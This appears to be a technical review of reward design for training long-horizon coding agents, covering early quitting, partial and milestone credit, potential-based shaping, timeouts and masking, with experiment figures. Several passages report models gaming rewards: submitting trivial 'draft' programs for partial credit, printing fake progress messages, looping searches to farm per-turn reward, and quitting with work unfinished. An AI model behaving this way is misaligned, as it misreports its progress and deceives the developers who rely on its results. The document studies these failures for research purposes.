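The harness in this benchmark checks every claim that a task is complete and resumes the run if the claim is wrong. Of these claims, 92% came from runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra made its first claim after a median of seven minutes and averaged 24 claims on each task it failed to solve. These counts probably overstate how often it would quit in ordinary use, because an agent that has seen one claim fail can use the next one just to test its work. Training in a harness like this would also give an agent little incentive to judge accurately whether it has finished, because a wrong claim would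 delay it only slightly.

### What each score costs

Suppose a developer trains an agent on 64 tasks and runs each task eight times, for two hours per run. That takes 64 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 agent-hours and produces 512 pass-or-fail scores. Each score carries at most one bit of information, so the developer needs at least two agent-hours per bit.

At the 5% success rate from the earlier example, only about 22 of the 64 tasks would, on average, produce both successes and failures. The runs on the other 42 would take 672 agent-hours and contribute nothing to the update.

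Running all 512 attempts at once shortens the wait to two hours but does not reduce the computation. A hundred such rounds run one after another would still take more than eight days.

Li and colleagues estimate that an attempt with a three-hour limit costs $48 on average at public list prices, with averages for individual models ranging from $3.71 to $397. At the overall average, a round of 512 attempts would cost about $25,000. A developer training its own model on two-hour runs would probably pay less per round, but would need many rounds.

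Later hours cost more than early ones because the harness sends the model a longer history at every step. In the same benchmark, the first hour accounted for 18% of spending and 58% of solved tasks. The third hour accounted for 51% of spending and 21% of solved tasks, so a solution in the third hour cost about eight times as much as one in the first. That estimate ignores discounts for resending the same text, so the true ratio is probably lower. Developers on a fixed budget still have a reason to prefer short runs, even if long runs are what teach persistence.

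Li and colleagues cite *Before the Rollout Ends* as evidence that predicting the final score from the early part of a run can make runs cheaper and improve the training of coding agents. *Before the Rollout Ends* also reports that learned predictors can be sensitive to changes in the agent or the harness. A predictor trained on agents that quit early may therefore underrate a slow start that a more persistent agent would turn into a success.

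### Asynchronous training and limited context

In the simplest form of training, every run in a batch must finish before the model is updated. If most runs take 30 minutes and one takes four hours, much of the hardware sits idle for three and a half hours. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes an asynchronous alternative. One set of graphics processors (GPUs) keeps producing runs while another updates the model as soon as enough runs have finished. The system then sends the updated model back to the first set.

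A long run may begin under one version of the model and end under another. The training method assumes that recent versions produced the runs, so runs from older versions can make learning unstable. For each piece of text in a run, the system in *GLM-5* compares its probability under the updated model with its probability when it was generated. The system ignores pieces whose two probabilities differ too much, and discards the whole run if the oldest version that produced any of it is too far behind the current one.

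The discard rule may weaken training against early quitting. Suppose the model changes every ten minutes and the system rejects runs that began more than eight versions ago. The system would keep a 30-minute run but reject a two-hour run, which began 12 versions ago. If only the long runs succeeded, the rule would remove the examples of persistence leading to success. Developers can reduce this risk by updating the model less often or accepting older runs, but training then becomes slower or less stable.

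Containers can also crash. *GLM-5* excludes runs that fail for this reason, so the model isn't penalised for faults it did not cause. If more than half of the runs in a group are valid, it replaces the excluded ones with copies of valid runs; otherwise it drops the group.

*KLong* had a different scheduling problem. Its runs reached the fixed time limit at the same time, overloading the judging model while the other machines were idle. The developers used the idle machines to start the next batch and carried unfinished runs over to the next round.

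Large developers also need to pause runs when other jobs take over the processors. Huang and colleagues save each container's state so that an interrupted run can resume. A single job can request up to 32,000 environments, so the 512 in the example above would be a small load. One machine can host up to 3,200 containers, since most do little while the model chooses its next action. Running the model needs much more hardware. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 12 training jobs that processed over 80 million runs, with up to 1,920 GPUs available for updating the model and up to 8,576 for producing runs.

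Long tasks can still overflow the context window under asynchronous training. To prevent this, a harness can ask the model to summarise its earlier work or can delete part of the record. *GLM-5* describes using deletion with agents that search the web, though during use rather than training. The harness keeps the results of the five latest rounds of tool calls and replaces older results with a short note. This raised accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 55.3% to 62.0%. If the history still grows too long, the harness removes all the tool calls and restarts with a fresh context.

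Removing text could cause early quitting, because an agent that no longer sees a requirement may conclude that it has met all of them. *KLong* reduces this risk by keeping the task description in every piece of a run. *DeepSeek-V4* instead enlarges the context window, training on sequences of up to a million tokens. This postpones the need to delete text, but a long history still takes a lot of compute to process.

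### What developers disclose about their tasks

Developers of open models give fairly detailed accounts of their training tasks. *GLM-5* describes more than 10,000 software environments in nine programming languages, along with thousands of command-line tasks that agents generated and checked. *DeepSeek-V4* names its training algorithm and describes length penalties and context windows that vary with the level of reasoning effort. *The Verification Horizon* gives the number of runs and the filtering rules, but identifies the model that produced the runs only as in-house.

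Closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally disclose less about how they build training tasks. The documents that *The Verification Horizon* cites from these two companies on agent grading and reward hacking mostly concern evaluation, monitoring and reward tampering. Such publications can show what a company looks for when a model misbehaves, but they omit the details outsiders would need to relate long-horizon training to when agents stop: the lengths of the training runs, the share of long tasks, the coverage of the verifiers, and the scores given to timeouts and honest handbacks.

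This gap also limits what researchers can learn from open models. The largest increase in running time in *KLong* came from imitating Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so some of the open agent's persistence comes from a model whose training tasks are not public.

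## Experiments comparing all-or-nothing, partial and milestone rewards

An agent works on a task with five equal milestones, passes four of them and quits. An all-or-nothing reward gives the run 0, the same as a run that ends after one minute. Plain partial credit gives it 0.8. Potential-based shaping, a method of giving milestone rewards, adds 0.2 for each of the four milestones and subtracts 0.8 when the agent quits, so the total is 0.

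### How shaping rewards progress but not quitting

Shaping starts from a potential Φ, a number that measures how far the work has got. Here it is the share of milestones passed. Each step that takes the work from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The factor γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential: 0.2 for passing a milestone, −0.2 for breaking one, and 0 for anything else. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

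[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum of the extra rewards depends only on the first and last potentials. The potential starts at 0, so if it also returns to 0 when the run ends, the extra rewards cancel out and only the outcome reward remains.

| Run | All-or-nothing | Partial credit | Shaping plus outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quits at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
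| Passes four milestones and quits | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| Passes all five | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 |

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the best course of action unchanged. For runs that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the last potential must not depend on the agent's actions. Developers usually meet this condition by setting the potential to 0 at every ending, including timeouts. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this reset is needed because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, and no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. Without the reset, the agent that quits after four milestones keeps its 0.8, as it would under plain partial credit.

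The reset increases what the agent gains by finishing instead of quitting. An agent that quits after four milestones loses the 0.8 it has earned. If it finishes, it gains 0.2 for the fifth milestone, loses 1 at the reset and gains 1 for the outcome, a net gain of 0.2. Finishing is therefore better by 1, the same as under an all-or-nothing reward. Under plain partial credit it is better by only 0.2. If the developer also gives 0 to runs that exceed a time limit, an agent with partial credit does better to quit at 0.8 unless its chance of finishing in time is above 80%.

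*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when only the goal earns an outcome reward, all runs that miss it have the same total, even with shaping. GRPO compares run totals, so it learns nothing from a group in which every run fails. Shaping can help there only if the training method gives credit to individual steps.

Plain partial credit provides a training signal even when every run in a group fails. If four runs quit after one milestone and four quit after four, their advantages are −1 and +1 respectively, so training discourages the earlier exits. But partial credit can also reinforce quitting. If one run finishes, six quit after four milestones and one completes none, their advantages are +0.98, +0.27 and −2.57 respectively. Training then makes the six early exits more likely, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would have given each of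 them an advantage of −0.38.

Developers can reduce this effect by making the last milestones worth more. *RefineRL* (2026), which trains models on programming contests, sets the reward to the square of the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure. With five tests, passing the last one is worth 36% of the full reward, but a program that fails only that test still earns 64%.

### How models exploit partial credit

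In *Agnostics* (2025), a partial reward encouraged a model to hand in unfinished work. Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, wrote programs in the language Lua. It received 1 for passing all tests and 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. During training, the partial reward it received rose faster than the full reward. The model often announced a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only "0". The trained models solved fewer problems than a comparison model on two test sets. They wrote one program per problem, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent with hours left would behave.

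Agents can also fake evidence of progress. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives a program −10 if it fails completely and adds 0.1 for each stage it completes, such as loading the data or training a model. The grader detects a stage by looking for a printed message. A separate copy of the model inserts these messages, because the agent in training could otherwise print "loaded data" without loading anything.

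Even when a model doesn't game the tests, its results can be a poor measure of progress. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) argues that a crude shortcut can pass many tests, while a nearly correct program with one small bug may fail most of them. Rewarding the share of tests passed can therefore favour the shortcut. Tests also differ in difficulty. If 80 of 100 tests check easy inputs, a program that handles only those scores 0.8. *Beyond Binary* (2026) calls a related problem cardinality bias and replaces the plain count with a weighted sum of test results.

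### The case for rewarding only the outcome

Pu and colleagues argue that developers don't need partial credit if they run each task enough times. They used their method, CANOPY, to train Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 90 AppWorld tasks with an all-or-nothing reward.

The paper attributes the apparent limits of outcome rewards to two bottlenecks. The first, signal starvation, is the lack of any update when every run in a group fails. The second, policy drift, occurs when training returns to the same few tasks so often that the model's choices narrow and it stops exploring. A small penalty for moving away from the original model helps prevent this drift, and removing it lowered performance by 7.0 percentage points.

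With a limit of 50 turns, the trained model solved 79.5% of 168 test tasks, averaged over four attempts, while the original model solved 22.8%. When Pu and colleagues retrained the model with the share of tests passed as the reward, it solved 77.7%, 1.8 points less. They trained each version only once and describe the gap as suggestive rather than established.

This comparison used groups of 32 attempts, large enough that groups in which every attempt failed soon disappeared. The result suggests that partial credit is unnecessary when a developer can run many attempts. Partial credit should help most in smaller groups, but Pu and colleagues did not test it with groups of eight. The main training run used 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 GPU-hours. The same number of attempts would take far more compute on tasks that last hours rather than dozens of turns.

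The experiment measured success and run length, but not early exits. Every early exit is a failed run, however, so early exits can't be more common than failures. By the end of training, the average reward on the training tasks was 0.997, so at most 0.3% of those runs were early exits. On the test tasks, 20.5% of runs failed, and any share of those failures could have been early exits.

Below that ceiling, success rates are a poor measure of quitting. For example, an agent might quit early in 40 of 100 runs and succeed in 30 of the other 60. If it still quits in 40 runs after training but succeeds in 48 of the other 60, its success rate has risen by 18 points only because it does better when it persists. Quitting could also fall without any change in the success rate if the runs that used to end early now time out.

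### Credit for the step that made progress

In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give credit to the individual actions that advance a software repair. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 1,952 tasks, with 16 runs per task and up to 200 turns per run.

The potential has two parts. One measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found and read. The other measures the share of initially failing tests that now pass, minus a penalty for breaking tests that used to pass. A second sandbox replays each edit and runs the tests while the agent continues to work, which adds only about two seconds to a run. The method credits each action with the resulting change in potential and a small share of later progress.

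These rewards are small. Suppose 4 of 16 runs succeed. The outcome part of the advantage is the run's own reward minus the average of the other 15, so every action in a failed run starts at −0.27. An action that repairs one of five failing tests gets 0.04, plus any credit for later progress. Training still discourages that action, but less than the unproductive actions around it.

Cui and colleagues cite the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell as inspiration, but do not describe resetting the potential at the end of a run. An agent that reads every relevant file, repairs four of five tests and submits therefore keeps 0.21 in milestone rewards, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the added rewards leave the best course of action unchanged. The missing reset may matter less than it would under plain partial credit, because submitting changes no files and so earns no milestone reward. The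 advantage assigned to submitting comes from the outcome, and is negative when the work is unfinished and other runs succeeded.

They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, with four attempts per task.

| Model | Verified: solved | Verified: turns | Pro: solved | Pro: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% | 85.8 |
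| Trained without milestone credit | 59.4% | 115.5 | 34.7% | 115.6 |
| Trained with milestone credit | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |

Milestone credit added 4.4 and 4.6 points. Cui and colleagues report the best of several checkpoints for each method and do not report how much results varied between training runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

The system drops repair tasks on which all runs had the same outcome and may try them again later. Milestone credit could therefore help only by showing which actions mattered in groups with both successes and failures. The usual argument for partial credit, that it allows learning when every run fails, does not explain the gain.

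The number of turns is harder to interpret. Training without milestone credit made runs about 45% longer on SWE-bench Verified, which could mean that the agent had learnt not to quit or that it had learnt to repeat useless checks. Milestone credit removed the increase while raising success, which suggests that many of the extra turns were unnecessary. But the average could also have fallen partly because failed runs ended sooner.

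The two versions also differ in how they reward runs that reach the turn limit with working code that the agent never submitted. With milestone credit, such a run earns the share of its turns that had passed when the code first worked, so it earns 0.5 if that was turn 100 of 200. Without milestone credit, it earns 0.6 regardless of when the code first worked. Milestone credit therefore penalises an agent more for continuing long after it has finished, which may explain part of the fall in turns.

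Cui and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to write whole repositories. Its score on NL2Repo-Bench rose from 25.7 before training to 28.0 with GRPO and 33.1 with milestone credit. Out of 500 turns allowed, it used an average of 107.3 before training, 124.3 with GRPO and 90.2 with milestone credit. The last average means that at most 18% of runs with milestone credit can have used all 500 turns. Low scores with most turns unused are consistent with agents often quitting early, although some runs may have filled the context window instead. Cui and colleagues did not count early exits.

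For these larger tasks, the method limits the reward for any one action. An action that fixes many tests gets credit for at most three, and one that breaks many loses credit for at most six. The rewards then no longer cancel when an agent breaks tests and repairs them. An agent that breaks 12 tests at once and repairs them three at a time loses credit for six and gains credit for 12. Cui and colleagues do not report this behaviour, and the action that does the damage still receives a penalty. But the general claim that rewarding differences in potential prevents this kind of gaming holds only without the limits.

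Milestones are easier to define in some environments than in others. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) detects them from visible changes, such as an agent in a simulated house picking up or heating an object. *MileGPO* (2026) infers them from the states that successful runs pass through. It reports that this alone can produce noisy credit, because not every state on the way to success marks real progress, so it weights milestones by how reliable they seem. The same problem arises with research agents. Many successful investigations may begin with a written plan, but writing one is a poor sign that an agent will finish.

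### Scoring a run before it ends

*Before the Rollout Ends* tests a more radical alternative called Contextual Early Reward, in which training runs stop after 40 turns and a judging model estimates how well each would have ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first compares old runs whose test results are known and writes a rubric for each task. A cheaper model then applies the rubric to the first 40 turns of new runs.

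The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested it on 200 others, repeating this with three different divisions of the benchmark. The original model solved 44.5% of the test tasks on average. Training on complete runs, with the share of tests passed as the final reward, raised this to 49.7%, and early scoring raised it to 51.6%. The 95% intervals of about ±1 point reflect chance in the evaluation but not differences between training runs, so the 1.9-point gap is weak evidence that early scoring trains the model better.

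The saving in computation is clearer. Early scoring used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, not counting those used to prepare the rubrics. It also discarded 9.9% of groups because their runs all scored the same, compared with 34.3% for training on complete runs. Rubrics can give different scores to two attempts that fail the same tests.

It is less certain whether those distinctions are right. The researchers took pairs of runs with different final rewards and checked whether the rubric gave a higher score to the run with the higher reward. It did so in roughly 60–65% of pairs, and in 60.9% of all 21,938 pairs collected during training, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They suggest that some disagreements may reflect useful work that the tests missed, or later events that the judge could not have foreseen.

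For early quitting, the cut-off at turn 40 matters more than the agreement rate. Complete runs averaged 60.2 turns in training, which means many ended after the part given to the judge. An agent that investigates well for 40 turns and would quit on the next one gets the same score as one that would carry on and finish. About 22.5% of the analysed rubrics assess exploration and diagnosis, on which an agent can do well without completing a repair. The method might still improve persistence indirectly, by teaching the agent to start well. The study measured success and token use, so its results don't establish whether this happened.

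### Gated rewards and two opposite failures

An older experiment, *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), did measure how runs end. It trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to repair software within 15 turns. The final reward was 10 for a working patch, 0 for a patch that failed the tests, −1 for an empty patch and −2 for never submitting. The agent could also earn up to 0.4 per turn for correctly formatted and successful tool calls.

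When the researchers simply added these rewards together, the share of runs on SWE-bench Verified that ended with a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training steps. This happened because an agent could earn more by never submitting than by submitting a wrong patch. Fifteen valid tool calls earn 6, so an agent that never submits still ends with 4, while submitting a wrong patch after five turns earns only 2. In the runs the researchers inspected, the agent repeated a text search until it reached the turn limit, so a count of early exits alone would have wrongly suggested that the problem was fixed.

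To solve this, they gave the intermediate rewards only if the final reward passed a threshold. In the main experiment, a run qualified by submitting a non-empty patch, even if it failed the tests. The submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 steps, but the agent still solved 0.2% of the tasks. These figures are averages over three random seeds.

The threshold prevented the endless searching, but the agent ended 71.4% of runs without changing any code, up from 28.0% before training. It changed the code before submitting in only 22.4% of runs. The final reward helps to explain the increase, because it was higher for submitting an empty patch than for running out of turns. Sun and colleagues present the higher submission rate as an improvement in task completion, but early quitting became much more common.

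The model was small and could not solve almost all of the tasks, so these results are weak evidence about current agents. The method also fared less well later. When Cui and colleagues adapted it for Qwen3.5-9B, the trained model solved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified and 34.1% of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 58.2% and 33.9% under ordinary GRPO.

### Whether the results conflict

Pu and colleagues found that partial credit slightly lowered success, while Cui and colleagues found that milestone credit raised it. Pu and colleagues used partial credit to change the score of the whole run, so every action in a run still had the same advantage, whereas Cui and colleagues gave each action its own credit.

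*ProCredit* (2026) compares these two uses directly. Crediting progress to the turn in which it occurred improved performance, but adding the same progress to the run's total score did not. Reducing the credit for early turns made the results worse. These results suggest both findings can be right, because a better score for the whole run may add little, while information about which action helped can be useful.

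Three of the experiments trained the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Experiment | Before training | Reward only at the end | With intermediate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | 31.3% | 47.9% | Not tested |
| Cui and colleagues | 53.6% | 59.4% | 63.8% |
| *Before the Rollout Ends* | 44.5% | 49.7% | 51.6% |

The starting scores differ by up to 22 points, more than any of the training methods added. Pu and colleagues switched off the model's extended reasoning and allowed 80 turns, while Cui and colleagues allowed 200 turns and provided special search and editing tools. Comparing the rows therefore cannot establish which method is best. In each of the lower two rows, the reward at the end produced more than half of the total improvement, and intermediate rewards added 4.4 and 1.9 points.

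None of these three experiments shows whether intermediate rewards make agents quit less often. Researchers could test this by training separate copies of one model with all-or-nothing rewards, plain partial credit, and shaping with a reset, using both small and large groups. If the incentives matter, the copies trained with plain partial credit should more often stop with most milestones passed and time remaining. Cui and colleagues may be able to answer part of the question without new training, because the second sandbox they used already records which tests pass after each edit. They could count how often each version submitted code that still failed tests, and how many turns it had left.

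## Experiments that change the reward for how a run ends

An agent can write working code and still earn no reward because it runs out of time before submitting it. Some training methods therefore base the reward on why a run stopped as well as on the work the agent produced.

In an early example, Golubev and colleagues trained an agent at the company Nebius in 2025 with a penalty for long runs. An agent that worked until the turn limit and failed scored −1, while one that immediately submitted a wrong patch scored 0.

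Doubling the turn limit in the second stage of training raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 35.7% to 39.0%. On two sets of newer tasks, the rate went from 36.5% to 35.0% and from 31.2% to 31.7%, changes small enough to be due to chance.

### Half credit for reaching a limit

*SWE-Master* trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. Each run could last up to 90 minutes or 150 turns. Early in reinforcement learning, the agent sometimes kept writing and revising its own tests without submitting anything. About 20% of runs hit a limit and scored 0, even though roughly a quarter of those runs had already solved the problem. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

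The developers responded by having the harness submit whatever code existed when a run reached a limit. They also changed the reward R:

- R = r if the agent submitted the code itself
- R = α × r if the run reached a limit on time, turns or tokens
- R = 0 if the container failed

Here r is 1 if the code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and the developers set α to 0.5. The 0 for a container failure doesn't punish the agent, because the method leaves those runs out of the update.

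*SWE-Master* attempts each task four times. A run's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. The table gives an example with one run of each kind.

| Run | Advantage if reaching a limit scores 0 | Advantage with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Submits working code | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| Reaches a limit with working code | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| Submits failing code | −0.33 | −0.50 |
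| Reaches a limit with failing code | −0.33 | −0.50 |

Training now encourages the work in the second run, though less than if the agent had submitted it. But the rule still treats an agent that submits failing code after one minute the same as one that is still working on failing code after 90.

Half credit can remove the incentive to stop before a limit. In the earlier example, stopping was worth 0.30 and continuing only 0.24. If code cut off at the limit passes 40% of the time, half credit (α = 0.5) raises the value of continuing to 0.36.

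Training was stable with the new reward. The agent solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 57.8% after training on demonstrations alone, and its average run grew from about 94 turns to 111. Its runs most often lasted 120 to 140 turns, while the earlier version tended to submit sooner. The harness showed the agent how many turns remained after each one, so it may have learnt to submit shortly before the limit.

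The developers did not test α on its own. In the comparison, they gave runs that reached a limit a score of 0 and left them out of the update, a practice borrowed from an earlier agent called DeepSWE. Training collapsed again. The two versions differed in the forced submission, the half credit and the treatment of runs in the update, so the comparison can't show which change prevented the collapse.

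### Leaving unfinished runs out of the update

Leaving runs out of the update is called masking. The usual argument for it is that a run that reached a limit is incomplete, so the model should not learn from it. The evidence on whether masking helps is mixed.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failure much like the one in *SWE-Master*. Many good runs were long and reached the limit, so masking removed most of the batch. The few runs left in each group tended to have the same score, which gave the model nothing to learn from. The remedy was to raise the limit so good runs could finish.

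*ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific software into training tasks, reports the opposite. Without masking, the average reward rose from 0.339 to 0.573 and then fell to 0.078, while runs lengthened from 34.9 turns to 49.5. With masking, the reward rose from 0.487 to 0.914 and runs shortened from 32.2 turns to 24.1. The comparison uses only one training run of each kind, and the two started from different rewards, so masking may not explain the whole difference.

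The content of the unfinished runs may matter more than their number. Masking discards useful examples if many of those runs contain working code. If most are loops, masking removes the penalty for looping, as Golubev and colleagues warned. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) trained coding models by masking over-long responses only if they met conditions such as not being repetitive. This made training more stable than masking all of them or none. Response length grew towards the limit faster when the method masked more responses.

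Some forms of masking could even teach an agent to quit. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, gives a negative reward to a run that reaches a limit. This reward counts towards the group's average, but the run itself is masked from the update. Suppose four runs quit with wrong answers and score 0, and four reach the limit and score −0.5. Under the usual GRPO formula, the runs that quit get an advantage of +1. Because the other four are masked, the update only makes quitting more likely.

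Giving unfinished runs a score of 0 does not always cause a collapse. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B repeatedly on 160 tasks that it could sometimes solve. The agent could earn a reward only if it submitted its work within 100 turns. Under this rule, its success rate rose to 74.5%, then began to collapse on the 42nd pass through the tasks as the agent made formatting errors. After the researchers added stricter format checks and fixed several faults in the training system, the agent achieved a 95.8% success rate on passes 200 to 230 under the same rule. The collapse in *SWE-Master* may therefore have had causes besides the zero reward.

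Liu and colleagues also warn about harnesses that repair an agent's mistakes during training. If the harness helps the agent past a malformed command and the run then succeeds, training reinforces the malformed command too. Forced submission carries a similar risk, because an agent can earn reward without learning to submit. Setting α below 1 reduces that risk.

### Rewarding a second attempt

In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to recover after a failed submission. If the agent's first patch fails the tests, the harness restores the original code and starts a second attempt, in which the agent sees its failed patch and the test results.

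The researchers compared two ways of rewarding a pair of attempts in which the first fails and the second succeeds. Trajectory-local rewards score each attempt separately, so the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Shared rewards give both attempts the final result, so each gets 1.

For example, suppose an agent starts a task four times. One run succeeds on the first attempt, one fails and then succeeds on the second, and two fail both attempts, for a total of seven attempts. Before division by the standard deviation, the failed attempt that led to a recovery has an advantage of −0.33 with trajectory-local rewards and +0.67 with shared rewards. Shared rewards could therefore teach an agent to submit a rough patch just to see the test results, since the first failure isn't penalized if the second attempt works.

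The results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified point in the expected direction:

| Measure | Trajectory-local rewards | Shared rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 43.2% | 41.4% |
| Solved within two attempts | 54.8% | 51.8% |
| Recovered after a failed first attempt | 20.4% | 17.7% |

These figures are weak evidence. Each column comes from a single random seed, and the models come from different points in training, step 67 for trajectory-local rewards and step 70 for shared rewards. When Liufu and colleagues tested the step-67 model with three seeds, it solved 216, 207 and 203 tasks at the first attempt, so chance could produce the nine-task gap between the two models at that attempt. By step 84, recovery with trajectory-local rewards had fallen to 15.7%, below the shared-reward figure in the table.

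In one run with shared rewards, success during training collapsed from 76.6% at step 28 to 2.3% at step 31. The researchers had also removed the penalties for invalid tool calls and malformed reasoning in that run. Another shared-reward run kept those penalties and recovered from a temporary drop, so sharing the reward was not enough by itself to cause the collapse.

A comparison with ordinary GRPO, averaged over three seeds, is somewhat stronger. The agent trained on second attempts solved 41.7% of tasks at the first attempt and 52.8% within two, compared with 38.9% and 48.5% for GRPO. But that agent also had more training runs to learn from. When the researchers kept the extra attempts but hid the failed patch and test results during training, the share solved within two attempts fell to 47.9%, so learning to use information about a failure seems to matter more than having another try.

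However, the harness controls whether the agent tries again. It runs the benchmark's own tests and restarts the agent when they fail, even if the agent was ready to stop. With up to 11 such attempts, even the untrained model went from solving 27.9% of tasks to 61.1%, and the trained model reached 70.7%. The hidden tests would not be available in ordinary use.

### Penalties for stopping too soon

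The *SWE-Master* agent would not stop, which is the opposite of quitting early. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) addresses the same problem by giving a reward of −1.5 to an agent that never submits. Most early submissions score close to 0, and without the penalty agents submitted less and less often over the first 20 training steps. Not submitting scores lower than any genuine attempt but higher than any dishonest one, so an agent gains nothing by faking a result to avoid the penalty.

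Few experiments penalize stopping too soon. *Long-MDR* penalizes failed runs with very few tool calls. It also encourages the agent to continue by itself, giving a bonus for a fully correct answer if the environment did not have to force the agent to use a tool.

The most direct test comes from image generation. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to inspect an image it had made and either edit it or declare it done. The model could make up to three edits. It received a penalty of 0.5 if it declared an image done and the verifier rejected the image.

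The reward starts from the final image's quality score, between 0 and 1. It adds credit for edits that improve the image and subtracts half of any loss in quality. It can favor damaging the image over stopping too soon. Suppose the verifier rejects an image that scores 0.6, and the model has one edit left. Stopping incurs a penalty of 0.5, so the model earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If it instead makes an edit that lowers the score to 0.4, it loses 0.1 for the drop in quality but avoids the stopping penalty because it has reached the edit limit, so it earns 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

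After reinforcement learning, the model repaired 64.94% of initially wrong images, up from 20.59%. Because the reward also gave credit for each improvement, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping penalty.

In a further variant, Fan and colleagues added a bonus for correctly stopping and a penalty for editing an image that was already correct. Accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and 112 of the 116 failures were premature stops. A likely reason is that both additions raise the expected reward for stopping, relative to editing, when the model can't tell whether its image is correct.

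Penalizing every stop that the verifier rejects would also punish a coding agent that correctly reports that a task is impossible. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proposes a fixed reward for abstaining for models that reason without tools. Such a reward would spare the coding agent, but it could bring back early quitting if set too high.

### From 150 turns to several hours

The coding experiments show that agents can learn to use more of a limited budget while solving more tasks. But none of them separately counts runs in which the agent submits unfinished work with plenty of time left, so they don't establish whether changing the reward for how a run ends makes early quitting rarer. Fan and colleagues study the decision to stop more closely, but their model can make at most three edits.

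The time limits are also short. *SWE-Master* allowed 90 minutes per run and *FC-SWE* allowed 30. *KLong* trained with limits of up to six hours, but it gave partial credit throughout and did not compare rewards for reaching a limit.

Half credit may help less on longer tasks. It preserved training signal in *SWE-Master* because about a quarter of the runs that reached a limit already contained a complete solution. If an agent is halfway through a six-hour project when time runs out, its code will probably fail some tests. Then r is 0, so α × r is 0 for any α. To distinguish that run from one that quit after a minute, developers would need to give partial credit for unfinished work, which would also give the agent an incentive to stop before the last part.

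In a useful experiment, researchers would train copies of one model on tasks lasting several hours, with α set to 0, 0.5 and 1, each with and without a penalty for submitting failing work early. They would then test every copy with a longer time limit than in training. An agent that had learnt to fill its budget would still stop near the old limit, while one that had learnt to finish the work would use the extra time only on tasks that needed it. The test set should include some impossible tasks, to check whether the penalty also discourages agents from honestly handing back work they cannot complete.

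## How often agents stop too soon or too late on long benchmarks

In two audits of long tasks, more failed runs timed out than stopped early. An audit of shorter software repairs found that successful agents often kept working long after their code was correct.

### How many failures are early exits

Li and colleagues ran each of 17 models once on each of their 46 command-line tasks, with a 90-minute limit per run. The tasks range from reproducing a published experiment to playing chess against a superhuman program. To set the difficulty, the researchers repeatedly ran the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro under the same limit and adjusted the tasks until they were hard but solvable in principle.

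A program grades the state of the container at the end of each run. The score R is the weighted average of the K subtask scores r, with weights w:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

The weights are equal by default, but the final goal can count for more. If an agent completes two subtasks of weight 1 and half of a final goal of weight 2, it scores (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75. A run needs at least 0.95 to pass. Hidden tests determine most of the score and include complications such as renamed fields, missing values and rotated images.

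Of the 782 runs, 50 passed, 241 scored below 0.05, and 491 earned partial credit without passing. Li and colleagues classified 660 failures by how the run ended.

| How the run ended | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 518 | 78.5% |
| Early exit | 124 | 18.8% |
| Fault in the harness | 18 | 2.7% |

The classification leaves out 72 of the 732 failures in the full set of runs. The early-exit rate therefore probably excludes Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models, which together passed 20 tasks. The other 15 models made 690 runs and passed 30, which leaves 660 failures, exactly the number classified.

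Agents stopped before solving the task in 124 of those 690 runs (18%). They chose to stop after solving it in at most 30 runs, so at least four in five decisions to stop came too early.

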